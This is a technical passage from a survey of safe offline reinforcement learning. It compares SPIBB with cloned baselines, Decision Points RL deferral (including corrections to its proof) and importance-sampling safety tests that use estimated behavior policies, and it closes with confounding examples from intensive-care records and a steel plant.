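The 2020 theorem does not apply to this experiment because its extra slack grows with the number of states, which is infinite here. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) notes that the SPIBB guarantees hold only for finite state and action spaces, and Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that Soft-SPIBB has no safety guarantee once a neural network estimates the values. Bounds for neural clones would cover only the loss from cloning, not the effect of the improvement step that follows.

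The user must therefore rely on well-chosen settings, and Simão and colleagues chose theirs using the simulator. For large datasets they tried thresholds from 2 to 5 and budgets from 0.4 to 1, and settled on a threshold of 3 and a budget of 0.6. For small datasets they tried thresholds from 0.5 to 3 and budgets from 0.6 to 2, and settled on a threshold of 1 and a budget of 0.8. They had used the same values with the true baseline, so estimating the baseline did not require new settings. But those earlier values also came from test flights, and they depend on the size of the dataset.

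Simão reports in his thesis that performance was stable over a wide range of settings, especially for Soft-SPIBB, so a moderately wrong setting might do little harm on this task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues still list tuning without access to the environment as an open problem.

### Whether anyone has repeated the comparison

No published study seems to have repeated the helicopter test with both true and cloned baselines. The thesis reprints the 2020 results. Only the half with the true baseline has an earlier counterpart. In Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments, SPIBB averaged 3.19 on datasets of 3,000 steps, compared with 2.85 in the 2020 results. That gap of 0.34 is more than half as large as the loss from using the neural clone (0.56), so results from different studies should not be mixed. The earlier experiments used only 20 datasets, with 15 training runs on each, so they are a weaker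 guide to how results vary between datasets.

The closest successor is deep-SPIBB, which always uses a neural clone. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested it on two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Catch, with ten datasets for each of five kinds of behavior policy. A version with separate budgets for training and for the final policy had the highest mean on nine of the ten combinations of task and behavior policy. On Atari games it scored two to four times as high as the clone alone. They did not run the algorithm with the true behavior policy, and ten datasets, or three per Atari game, are too few to estimate a 1% quantile. The results support the claim that deep-SPIBB can improve on a clone, but not that the resulting policy is safe relative to the original one.

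Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that their method can always recover the behavior policy's performance if the user sets the budget low enough. But with a budget of zero, the method returns the clone. They mention in a footnote that the clone may have errors, and they expect cloning to be easier than estimating uncertainty. On the helicopter task with small datasets, falling back on the neural clone would have given a return of 1.47 instead of 2.27.

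*Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports less favorable results for training targets that switch between a cloned policy and a value-maximizing one, depending on how well the data appear to cover the situation. These hybrids sometimes outperformed the alternatives, but often did worse than both strategies they combine. The estimate of data coverage was also hard to tune for each dataset. On the helicopter task, by contrast, a simple distance between states measures coverage reasonably well, because the state has only four dimensions.

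## Deferring to the original decision maker instead of estimating it

In the helicopter test, SPIBB with a cloned baseline could fall back only on the clone, which performed clearly worse than the original policy. In a hospital, however, the doctors who produced the log are usually still at work, so a learned policy can defer uncertain cases to them. Sharma and colleagues used this idea in Decision Points RL (DPRL), which recommends an action only where the log gives good evidence for one and outputs "defer" everywhere else. Zhang (2020) had already used the term "decision points" in a Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Batch Reinforcement Learning*.

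### The algorithm for finite state spaces

DPRL works with logged returns, the discounted sums of the rewards that a run collected from some step onward.

1. For each state s, average the returns from the first visit to s in every run that reached it. This gives V̂(s).
2. For each action a in s, average the returns from the first time each run took a there. This gives Q̂(s,a).
3. Keep the action if the log contains the pair at least N∧ times and Q̂(s,a) ≥ V̂(s).
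4. Call every state with at least one kept action a decision point, and defer in all others.
5. Where a decision point has several kept actions, choose among them by planning in a reduced decision process.

The four-action state from earlier sections had 20 logged decisions, and the threshold was 5. The average returns below are invented.

| Action | Count | Average return | SPIBB with counted baseline | DPRL |
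|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The average over all 20 returns is 0.48. Only action 2 has both enough observations and an average at least that high, so DPRL always takes it. DPRL can drop action 3 after just two runs with it, because action 2 only has to match the state's average, which is computed from all 20 returns. If the two runs with action 3 had averaged 0.90, the state's average would be 0.51. No action with enough observations would reach that, so DPRL would defer.

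An action also passes if its average equals the state's average. So if doctors have always made the same choice in a state, and have made it often enough, DPRL recommends that choice. The state counts as a decision point even though the policy doesn't change there.

The reduced process's only states are the decision points. Suppose a run takes action a at decision point s, passes through two states where DPRL defers, and then reaches decision point s′. DPRL treats this stretch as a single transition from s to s′, with reward r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ and a discount of γ³ on everything after it. DPRL averages over all such stretches to get the transition probabilities, rewards and discounts, then uses policy iteration to find the best kept action at each decision point. Unlike Q̂, this planning accounts for the new policy's actions at later decision points.

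As printed, the procedure records only stretches that end at another decision point, so it omits the last stretch of every run and its rewards. If the only reward is for survival at the end, the reduced process will usually omit it. An action after which many patients die before the next decision point would be evaluated only on the patients who reached that point. Treating the end of a run as another state would fix this. The omission can lead to a poor choice among the kept actions, but it does not affect the safety guarantee, which covers any choice among them.

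### Why logged returns are enough

Suppose doctors gave drug A to ten patients in the same recorded state and drug B to ten others. The patients on drug A then developed ten different conditions, each appearing only once in the log. Six patients on drug A recovered, and three on drug B. With a return of 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, the average return is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.45 for the state.

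To value drug A, SPIBB needs the doctors' action probabilities in all ten follow-up states. Estimating these from counts would treat the single decision recorded in each state as what the doctors always do there. DPRL doesn't need these probabilities. Each of the ten returns is a sample of what happens when a patient gets drug A and the doctors then carry on as usual, which is also what happens if DPRL recommends A and defers afterwards. The average return therefore already includes the effects of the doctors' later choices, good and bad.

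Deferral also restores a condition of the SPIBB proof, which fails when the baseline is estimated, because the original decision maker takes the uncertain actions. If the threshold is so high that no pair reaches it, DPRL leaves every decision to the doctors, so performance does not fall.

Sharma and colleagues built a test problem much like the drug example. The behavior policy usually takes a safe action with middling outcomes. A second action leads to many rarely visited states with good outcomes, and a third leads to many rarely visited states with bad ones. Pessimistic Q-iteration (PQI), which assigns low values to poorly covered state-action pairs, did badly even with fairly large logs, because the rarely visited states that follow the good action lowered its estimated value. DPRL needs many observations of the action itself, but not of the states that follow.

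### The guarantee

For rewards that are never negative, Sharma and colleagues state that DPRL meets the safety criterion with probability at least 1 − δ and the slack

ζ = (V_max / (1−γ)) · √( log( C(N∧)/δ ) / N∧ )

C(N∧) is the number of state-action pairs that the log contains at least N∧ times. The numbers of states and actions do not appear.

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which expresses the new policy's gain over π_b as a discounted sum over the states that the new policy visits. Each visit contributes the advantage of the action taken, Q(s,a) − V(s), where both values assume that π_b acts afterwards. A deferred state contributes zero on average because the same person decides as before. At a decision point, the estimated advantage is at least zero and is based on at least N∧ observations, so the true advantage is unlikely to be far below zero. If the true advantage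 is at least −ε for every kept action, the total loss is at most ε/(1−γ).

Unlike the 2020 theorem, this argument holds whichever states the new policy visits. If the new policy often enters a rarely logged state, DPRL defers there, so repeated visits cause no more loss than a single visit.

The table compares the bounds for a process with 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05. The SPIBB row assumes a known baseline and leaves out the predicted gain. The last row gives a corrected version of the DPRL bound, derived below.

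| Bound | Slack at N∧ = 7 | N∧ needed for a slack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | 282 | 56 million |
| DPRL, all 200 pairs well observed | 22 | 330,000 |
| DPRL, 20 pairs well observed | 19 | 240,000 |
| DPRL, corrected | 32 | 720,000 |

At a threshold of 7, all of these bounds are useless because returns in this process can differ by at most 1. But the data needed for a meaningful guarantee falls by a factor of more than 100, and DPRL does not need the baseline.

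A fairer comparison uses the improved SPIBB bounds of Wienhöft and colleagues. In the 100-state example where those bounds require more than 10 million observations per pair, the DPRL theorem requires at most 330,000. Much of the remaining difference seems to come from constants. The factor in front of the logarithm in the original SPIBB formula is 32 times DPRL's. SPIBB must bound the error of an entire transition model, while DPRL bounds only the error of average returns.

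SPIBB's bound can in principle certify an improvement, but DPRL's cannot because its slack is never negative. DPRL's proof uses only that the estimated advantages are at least zero. A version that used their actual sizes could also certify an improvement.

The factor 1/(1−γ) is also larger than necessary because it counts every step as a decision point. If the new policy defers at 95% of its steps, weighted by the discount, the slack could be a twentieth of the stated value. The log does not measure that share directly because it contains the states that the old policy visited, not those the new policy would visit.

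### Errors in the proof

The estimated advantage Q̂(s,a) − V̂(s) is the difference between two averages that share data, since a run that took action a in s counts toward both. Sharma and colleagues split the return from each such run into the part before the action and the part after it. They then treat all the pieces as independent and their averages as equal to the true values.

That fails once the proof has fixed which runs took which action. Suppose action a always returns 1, action b always returns 0, and the doctors choose each with probability 0.5. If 12 of 20 runs took a, then Q̂ is 1 and V̂ is 0.6, so the estimated advantage of a is 0.4, while the true advantage is 0.5. Each action's return is certain, so the whole error comes from the doctors' choices, which the proof does not treat as random.

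So DPRL does not completely avoid the sampling error in the action frequencies. When each run visits s at most once, V̂(s) equals the average of the Q̂ values weighted by those frequencies, as if DPRL had used the counted baseline in that state. Unlike SPIBB, DPRL relies on these frequencies only in states with at least N∧ logged decisions, where the error is limited.

Bounding the errors of Q̂ and V̂ separately fixes this. Each estimate averages independent returns from different runs, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to both. Adding the two errors makes the slack about 1.4 times as large. N∧ must then count runs rather than visits, because a pair that recurs ten times in one run gives only one independent return.

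Another problem is the union bound, which sums the failure probabilities of the C(N∧) pairs that reached the threshold. The log determines which pairs those are, and the selection can depend on the returns. For example, a treatment given on the recovery ward reaches the threshold only if enough patients did well after earlier treatments. A union bound requires a list fixed in advance, and the simplest such list contains all |S|·|A| pairs.

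With both repairs, the slack is

ζ = (V_max / (1−γ)) · √( 2·log( 2·|S|·|A| / δ ) / N∧ )

The slack again depends on the sizes of the state and action spaces, but only through the logarithm. The Pacman benchmark has about 472,000 state-action pairs, of which perhaps 1,000 are well observed. Including all the pairs instead of only the well-observed ones makes the slack only about a quarter larger.

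Splitting the data would be another way to fix the list. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) do this for one-step treatment decisions in *Policy Learning with Abstention*. They use half of the data to find a set of near-optimal policies and let each abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one, then use the other half to choose among the resulting policies. DPRL could likewise select its decision points on one half of the log and estimate the advantages on the other. But halving the observations would make the slack about 40% larger, so listing all the pairs usually adds less slack.

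The last line of the theorem's proof also has 2N∧ under the root where the theorem has N∧, which would make the slack about 30% smaller. The second-to-last line leads to N∧, so the 2N∧ is a mistake. The same mistake appears in the theorem for continuous states.

These problems concern the October 2024 preprint, which Sharma and colleagues had not revised by December 2025. The paper appeared at AISTATS in May 2025, and its abstract there still describes guarantees that depend only on the counts of frequently observed pairs. With the corrected slack, the central claim still holds despite these errors. Deferral gives a safety guarantee without any action probabilities, and from far less data than the original SPIBB bound requires.

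### Nearest neighbors and the Atari games

For continuous states, DPRL calculates V̂ and Q̂ each time it encounters a new state s. It finds all logged states within a distance r of s and averages the returns that followed them, over all neighbors for V̂ and separately for each action for Q̂. The tests for keeping an action are the same. If several actions pass, DPRL takes the one with the highest Q̂, and if none passes, it defers.

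This version values each action as if the original decision maker took over immediately afterwards, even where DPRL will intervene again at the next step. It does not plan ahead and has no reduced process.

The guarantee replaces C(N∧) with the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the well-observed region, and adds a penalty of 3ε_r, where ε_r is the largest difference in an action's true value between neighboring states. But this penalty is an error per decision, and the lemma sums such errors over the whole run, so the penalty should be 3ε_r/(1−γ), which is twenty times as large for γ = 0.95. The user also does not know ε_r, which can be large near a sharp boundary, such as the speed at which the helicopter's motor melts.

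Sharma and colleagues tested this version on five Atari games: Qbert, Pong, Freeway, Bowling and Amidar. Each log contained 100,000 steps. Their main text describes the behavior policy as a careless expert that takes the worst action half the time, but the appendix describes a milder policy, an even mixture of a network trained for 10 million steps and the same network after 1 million steps. They compared DPRL with PQI, SPIBB and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which penalizes high value estimates for actions outside the log.

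The paper reports that DPRL consistently learned good policies, but it plots the scores without listing them. The evaluation used 20 episodes of play after training, which is too few to measure rare failures. The paper also lists the best settings for each game and algorithm, but someone with only logged data could not choose these settings by playing the game.

Another complication in the comparison with SPIBB is that SPIBB used a clone of the behavior policy, fitted with random forests. DPRL needs no clone for training, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating it requires access to the behavior policy, which has to act when DPRL defers. In a simulator the original policy is available, so DPRL falls back on the original while SPIBB falls back on the clone. Part of any difference in score therefore comes from the quality of the clone. The same applies to their GridWorld comparison.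 Running SPIBB with the true behavior policy on the Atari games would separate the effect of the clone from that of the algorithm.

### What deferral requires

A deferring policy cannot run on its own. If it must replace a retired control system, or give advice at night when no specialist is on duty, it has no one to defer to, and a clone may be the only fallback. Testing the policy before deployment is also harder. Sharma and colleagues suggest either off-policy evaluation or a silent trial, in which the system makes recommendations that nobody follows.

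The decision maker must also stay the same. In the drug example, the value of 0.6 for drug A depends on how the doctors treated patients afterwards. Suppose new staff monitor patients on drug A less closely, and its recovery rate falls to 0.2 while that of drug B stays at 0.3. Always giving A now returns 0.2, while the old even mixture would have returned 0.25, so the recommendation has become harmful although DPRL made no mistake with the log. Using the system might also cause such a change, if doctors who see only the deferred cases lose practice with the others.

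People's accuracy also varies over much shorter periods. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. In the same paper, the accuracy of nine people who labeled simple images and passed the attention checks fell by more than 10 percentage points in the second half of their session.

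Daily variation alone need not invalidate DPRL's averages. If the log covers the whole day and the system operates over the same hours, the returns average over alert and tired doctors in roughly the right proportions. The averages are misleading if the log comes from the day shift and the system runs mostly at night. Mou and colleagues' remedy is a model that tracks the expert's recent accuracy and defers less when it drops. This requires data on whether earlier decisions were correct, which can be collected for a diagnosis that someone later verifies, but for a treatment, nobody observes what the alternative would have done.

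Even with a stable decision maker, DPRL changes few actions. It can improve on a choice only where people have tried something better often enough. In the grid cells where the careless expert chooses badly, DPRL defers and the mistakes continue until one of the rarely taken alternatives reaches the threshold. Raising N∧ makes each recommendation more reliable but rules out the best action in more states. On the intensive-care data, DPRL deferred more than 95% of the time. Sharma and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, because a physician can review a short list of changes.

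Part of the reason is that DPRL cannot pool data from different states, apart from close neighbors. Sawarni and colleagues can, because they search over simple rules that apply to all patients, such as shallow decision trees. But comparing these rules requires correcting for which patients received which treatment, so an unknown behavior policy becomes a problem again. When the policy is unknown, their method estimates both the treatment probabilities and the outcomes, and its guarantee includes a term for the product of the two estimation errors.

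SPIBB could also use deferral, at the level of single actions. The doctor would first enter an intended action. The system would keep that action if it is uncertain in the current state and otherwise replace it with the well-observed action that has the highest estimated value. Each uncertain action would then keep the probability the doctor gives it, and the remaining probability would go to the chosen well-observed action. This is the Π_b-SPIBB rule, applied without knowing π_b. The planning step could take its values from logged stretches between well-observed actions, much as DPRL's reduced process does. Sharma and colleagues do not test this version. It would require the doctor to make every decision, including those the system overrides.

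## Testing a new policy by importance sampling with estimated action probabilities

A policy that must run without its original decision maker cannot defer to them, so it needs a different safeguard. One option is to test the policy on logged data and deploy it only if it passes. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) built a method around such a test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. Unlike SPIBB, the method doesn't copy anything from the baseline, but its test still uses the behavior policy's action probabilities.

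### The safety test

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for one candidate policy that has a high estimated return and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the baseline's return. Otherwise, report that there is no solution and keep the baseline.

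The test set judges only one candidate because each test can wrongly pass a bad policy with probability δ, so testing two would allow a failure probability of up to 2δ. Step 4 needs only the average logged return of the baseline. The action probabilities enter in step 3, through importance sampling, which multiplies the return of each logged run by the weight

w = Π_t π_new(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t)

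If the new policy would produce a run twice as often as the behavior policy, that run gets a weight of 2. The transition probabilities cancel in this ratio because both policies act in the same process. With the true π_b in the denominator, the weighted return X = w · (return of the run) has expected value ρ(π_new, M), provided π_b has a nonzero probability of taking every action that the new policy might take.

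The lower bound comes from a companion paper by the same three researchers, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and cut off weighted returns above a limit c, which can only lower their average. With n test runs, the bound is

Ȳ − s·√( 2·log(2/δ) / n ) − 7c·log(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

where Ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the cut-off values. For n = 1,000, c = 10, s = 1 and δ = 0.05, the two deductions are about 0.086 each, so a candidate needs an estimated return 0.17 above the baseline's to pass.

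This bound is exact but conservative. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, it needed 900 trajectories to certify an improvement, or 400 with a search that guards against overfitting. Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate bounds, a t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the log to measure how much the estimate varies. When they repeated the procedure and collected new data with each improved policy, the bootstrap certified improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. The share of wrongly approved policies stayed below 0.6% on Mountain Car and was zero in the other two tasks, below the allowed rate δ of 5%.

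Thomas's 2017 erratum, *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects the failure probability over k rounds of improvement from 2δ to kδ, so ten rounds at δ = 0.05 can fail with probability up to 0.5. Repeated improvement does ease the problem of unknown action probabilities, because data collected after the first deployment come from a policy whose probabilities are recorded.

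For the first round, however, we must know the policy that produced each trajectory. If the log records people's decisions, we have to use an estimate π̂_b in the denominator at every step. In the four-action state from earlier sections, action 3 had a true probability of 0.15, but the estimate from counts was 0.10. This error makes the weight of every trajectory that takes action 3 there 1.5 times what it should be.

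### Why an estimate can beat the truth

Suppose a single decision has two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and the behavior policy chooses each with probability 0.5. In a log of ten decisions, the first action occurs seven times and the second three times. The new policy always takes the first action, so its true return is 1.

With the true probabilities, each of the seven decisions has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the estimated return is 7·2/10 = 1.4. With the counted probabilities, the weight is 1/0.7, and the estimate is 7·(1/0.7)/10 = 1.0. The first action came up more often than expected, and the counted probability corrects for that.

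The same correction works in every log that contains the first action. Only one of the 1,024 possible logs of ten decisions lacks it, and the estimate for that log is 0. Over all these logs, the root mean squared error is 0.32 with the true probabilities and 0.03 with probabilities estimated from counts. Using the estimated probabilities introduces a small bias, since the average estimate is 0.999 instead of 1, but the variance is much lower.

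In *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain the gain by rewriting the estimate. In a one-step problem like this one, importance sampling with counted probabilities is the same as averaging the logged rewards for each action separately, then weighting those averages by the new policy's action probabilities. The estimate therefore no longer depends on how often the behavior policy happened to choose each action.

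The size of the gain depends on the rewards. If they were 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, both versions would give the correct answer, 0, because the seven weighted rewards would all be zero. Counting also can't correct for chance variation in the rewards or transitions, whose true probabilities are unknown.

### The experiments

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, tested whether the gain carries over to sequential decisions. Their first task was a 4-by-4 grid with runs of up to 100 steps. Over 100 trials, replacing the true action probabilities with ones estimated from counts lowered the mean squared error of every variant of importance sampling they tried.

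The choice of data for estimating the behavior policy affected the error. When they fitted the policy to a separate log, the error was high for small samples and approached the error with true probabilities only as the log grew. Sampling error differs between logs, so action frequencies in a separate log cannot correct for the sampling error in the log under evaluation. Fitting the policy to both logs together also did worse than using only the log under evaluation.

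The second task had five states, two actions and runs of five steps. The behavior policy took the first action with probability 0.6 and the new policy with probability 0.4. Hanna and colleagues also estimated policies that depend on earlier states and actions, although the true behavior policy depended only on the current state. With small and medium logs, only the estimate that used the current state alone gave a lower error than the true probabilities. With large logs, the estimate that used the whole history had a mean squared error of about 10⁻³¹, more than 20 orders of magnitude below that of the estimate that used three earlier steps.

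An error of 10⁻³¹ is just computer rounding, and it was this small because the task was unusually favorable. The reward was 1 for the first action and 0 for the second in every state, and neither policy's action probabilities varied between states. The return therefore depended only on the actions, and using estimated probabilities corrects for chance in which actions were taken. In most tasks, randomness in transitions and rewards would leave a much larger error.

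The gains were smaller with continuous states and actions. In a 20-step task of steering a point toward a goal, estimated probabilities improved two variants of importance sampling but made little difference to a third, which divides by the sum of the weights. Further tests used two simulated robots, with 200 trials of 400 trajectories each. On one robot, estimates that used a neural clone of the behavior policy, chosen by its fit to held-out data, had lower error than estimates that used the true policy. The difference was not statistically significant on the other robot.

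The best-fitting clone did not give the most accurate estimate of the return. On the first robot, a smaller network with a worse fit had about 25% less error. Early in training, the clones gave the logged actions probabilities that were too low, which made the weights too large and the estimated returns too high. Later, the estimates became too low. They were about right at some point in between, but Hanna and colleagues found no rule for stopping there. Stopping too early is the dangerous mistake for a safety test, because it makes bad candidate policies look good.

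### Longer histories lower the variance and raise the bias

Conditioning the estimated action probabilities on the past can help even when the true probabilities don't depend on it. Suppose doctors choose the second treatment without regard to the first. In a finite log, patients who got drug A first may still have received drug B second more often than others by chance. An estimate that takes the first treatment into account also corrects for this imbalance.

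Zhou and colleagues proved that the effect is general for large logs. For an estimate based on the k previous steps and runs with a last step T, they show

MSE = V_k/n + O( (k+1)·C^(2T)·R_max² / (n^(3/2)·ε²) )

Here V_k is a variance that never increases as k grows, and the second term bounds the bias. C is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the new policy and any candidate behavior policy give an action, and ε is the smallest probability a candidate may give any action. The second term shrinks faster than the first as n grows, so for large logs a longer history is at least as good as a shorter one. But the second term also grows with k, and it grows exponentially with the length of the run, T. For C = 1.5 and T = 20, the factor C^(2T) is about 11 million.

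In the extreme case, every history in the log is unique, and a counted estimate gives each logged action a probability of 1. Each run's weight is then too small by a factor equal to the true probability of its actions. For ten decisions with probability 0.5 each, that factor is 1/1,024. A test using these weights is safe but useless, because it will reject nearly every candidate policy.

The theorem assumes that the true policy is among the candidates and that no candidate gives any action a probability of zero. Probabilities estimated from raw counts violate the second condition whenever an action never appears in the data for a state. The benefit also depends on the estimator. A doubly robust estimator, which combines importance sampling with predicted returns, gains nothing in large samples if those predictions are correct. Adding history increases the variance of marginalized importance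 sampling, which compares how often each policy visits a state-action pair.

Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing the history length by weighing the estimated variance against a penalty of k·log(n). The penalty should be added to the quantity being minimized, but their printed formula subtracts it, which would reward long histories.

### Errors that multiply over a run

Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, reach a much darker conclusion about estimated probabilities. Let λ be the largest relative error in any of them, so that λ = 0.05 allows an estimate between 0.475 and 0.525 for a true probability of 0.5. For returns that are never negative and runs of H steps, they bound the bias by

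( (1/(1−λ))^H − 1 ) · ρ(π_new, M)

The bound follows directly from the weight, which is a product of H ratios, each too large by a factor of at most 1/(1−λ).

| Largest relative error λ | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 22% | 173% |
| 5% | 67% | 179% | about 16,800% |

Keeping λ small takes many observations, especially for rare actions. Estimating an action's probability in a given state with a typical relative error of 5% takes 400 decisions in that state if the probability is 0.5, and 7,600 if it is 0.05.

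The bias can grow this fast in a tree of depth H where each node offers two actions, left and right. The only reward is 1, at the leaf reached by going left H times. The behavior policy chooses at random with equal probability, and the new policy always goes left, so its return is 1. If the estimated behavior policy gives left a probability of (1−λ)/2 at every step along this path, the expected importance sampling estimate is (1−λ)^(−H). For λ = 0.05 and H = 20, that is about 2.8, although no policy can earn more than 1.

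Liu and colleagues also ran a 15-step navigation test with five actions. They estimated the behavior policy from the most similar states in a set of training trajectories. An average absolute error of 0.06 in the action probabilities could cause an error of more than 50% in the estimated return.

This does not contradict the results of Hanna and colleagues, because the two analyses use probabilities estimated from different data. The bound of Liu and colleagues assumes that the probabilities are estimated from a separate log. If they are estimated from counts in the same log, the errors in the tree cancel. Every run that takes the first action at one node arrives at the next node on the path, so the count in the numerator of one estimated probability is the denominator of the next. The estimated return is therefore exactly 1 if at least one run reached the rewarded leaf, and 0 otherwise.

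With 1,000 runs of ten steps, the estimate using counted probabilities is exactly right in 62% of logs and 0 in the rest. The estimate using the true probabilities is at least 2.05 in 26% of logs. Counting from the same log is therefore both more accurate and safer in this tree, which is the worst case for counting from separate data. The cancellation is only partial when different paths lead to the same state, and it fails if the counts are smoothed.

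Smoothing is a common precaution against probabilities of zero. Suppose the behavior policy always takes the same one of four actions, and each state occurs 20 times in the log. Adding one to every count turns the estimated probability of that action from 1 into 21/24 = 0.875. A candidate that simply copies the behavior policy for 20 steps then gets a weight of (1/0.875)²⁰, or about 14, on every run. The test would credit it with 14 times its real return. (Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove the error in this example, but not in general.)

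Importance sampling can be inaccurate on long runs even when the action probabilities are known exactly. On a pole-balancing task with runs of around 190 steps, importance sampling with the true behavior policy had a root mean squared error of 194.5. Liu and colleagues' method, which learns a model of the environment and does not need the behavior policy, had an error of 0.41.

### Why lower error does not restore the confidence bound

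The exact bound of Thomas and colleagues requires weighted returns that are independent and have a mean of ρ(π_new, M). Estimating π_b from the same log violates both conditions, because every weight then depends on every run and the average is biased. Estimating π_b from a separate log, such as the training set, makes the weighted returns independent once the estimate is fixed, but the bias remains and the gain in accuracy from using the same log is lost.

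Mean squared error is also an average over logs, whereas δ limits the share of logs in which a bad policy passes the test. The proof that estimated probabilities reduce variance holds only in the limit of large logs, and only if the candidate behavior policies include the true one.

If the candidate models of the behavior policy do not include the true policy, more data makes the test worse. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severe cases and half are mild. Doctors give drug A to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, and give drug B to everyone else.

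| | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | Recovery under the doctors' policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Mild cases | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| All patients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

A clone that ignores severity gives each drug a probability of 0.5. For a policy that always prescribes A, importance sampling with this clone converges to 0.9·0.8 + 0.1·0.2 = 0.74. This is above the doctors' 0.70, so with enough data the test will almost always approve a policy whose true recovery rate is 0.5. A clone that accounts for severity solves the problem, but it can't be learned from a log that omits severity, as hospital data may.

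### Bounds that allow for an unknown behavior policy

One way to repair the exact bound is to divide by an upper confidence limit for each action probability instead of an estimate. Because the scaled returns are never negative, a denominator that is too large can only lower the weighted return. If the limits come from the training set and all of them hold with probability at least 1 − δ′, the probability of wrongly approving a policy is at most δ + δ′. A state with a single logged decision does not invalidate the bound, because its limit is close to 1. The argument requires that the behavior policy depend only on the recorded state.

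This protection can greatly reduce the weight of a long run. One example has 200 state-action pairs, δ′ = 0.05 and actions with probability 0.5. With 1,000 decisions per state, the upper limit is about 0.564, so a 20-step run keeps only 9% of its proper weight. With 100,000, it keeps 77%. A candidate that changes the behavior policy in only a few states would lose less weight if the test could cancel the unknown probabilities wherever the two policies agree, but the candidate would have to be defined relative to the original decision maker, as in deferral.

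In *Importance Sampling in Reinforcement Learning with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2021) suggest a bootstrap instead. Refitting the clone to each resampled log would make the interval account for the clone's sampling error. They note that the interval would be only approximate, and list exact confidence bounds for estimated probabilities as future work. A bootstrap also cannot detect the error in the drug example, because the clone fitted to each resampled log would have the same error.

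Doubly robust estimators can tolerate larger errors in the probabilities. According to the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), their confidence intervals are valid for large samples if the estimated weights and the predicted returns both converge faster than N^(−1/4). The two errors multiply, so at N = 10,000, errors of around 0.1 in each contribute about 0.01 to the result, which is about the size of ordinary sampling error. The guarantee does not cover small logs.

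Other methods avoid action probabilities. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) computes confidence intervals from data that unknown behavior policies collected, and proves them valid for finite samples as well as in the limit. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives finite-sample intervals for data from a mixture of arbitrary unknown policies. Both methods use the new policy's value function, the expected return from each state and action, so the user has to choose a set of functions that can represent it. The main risk is then choosing an unsuitable set rather than cloning the behavior policy inaccurately.

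Either interval could replace importance sampling in step 3 of the safety test, as long as the test set stays separate from the data used to find the candidate. In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020), Kostrikov and Nachum study a simpler alternative, a bootstrap around a learned model or value function. It gives correct intervals when the log is large and covers the new policy's actions well, conditions that they say often fail in practice. In *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022), Shi, Zhu and colleagues construct intervals for cases where the logged decisions depended on unrecorded facts. These intervals are valid if the log also records variables through which the actions affect what happens next.

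## Intensive-care records and a steel plant: behavior the recorded state does not explain

A longer log reduces the sampling error in an estimated baseline, but it does not remove the error that arises when the logged decisions depended on information missing from the recorded state. No function of that state can reproduce the behavior policy, and the estimate converges to an average over the missing information. How much harm this does depends on whether the missing information influenced only the decisions or also their outcomes.

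### A launch rule that depends on the clock

Simão's thesis describes how Kosiorek (2020) tested SPIBB on a simulated steel plant. Each batch of scrap travels in a ladle through stations for melting, decarburization, refining and casting. Processing times vary at random, so it is hard to know when to launch the next ladle. The simulator's built-in rule bases this decision on the time since the last launch. Kosiorek used the rule to produce the log and looked for a better policy based on the ladles' current positions. SPIBB steadily improved on the rule, with a higher yield and less idle time.

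Nobody had to estimate the rule, but it still did not meet SPIBB's requirements. SPIBB has to look up the baseline's probability for every uncertain action in every state, and the positions alone may not determine what a clock-based rule would do. Adding the time to the state solves this, but if the time can take 30 values, the table may need up to 30 times as many states, each with fewer observations. A fixed rule also takes the same action every time in each enlarged state, so the log contains no alternative to switch to. In Simão's own test with a deterministic behavior policy, on a simulated computer network, ordinary SPIBB found no improvement, and only versions that share data between states with common features found one.

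Leaving the time out of the state and counting actions creates a different problem. Suppose the rule launches a ladle every ten minutes, and the state groups positions too coarsely to show how long ago the last ladle left. The baseline estimated from counts then launches with probability 0.1 in every minute. The gap between launches is three minutes or less in 27% of cases and more than twenty minutes in 12%, whereas under the real rule it is always ten. More data does not fix this, because it only brings the estimate closer to 0.1.

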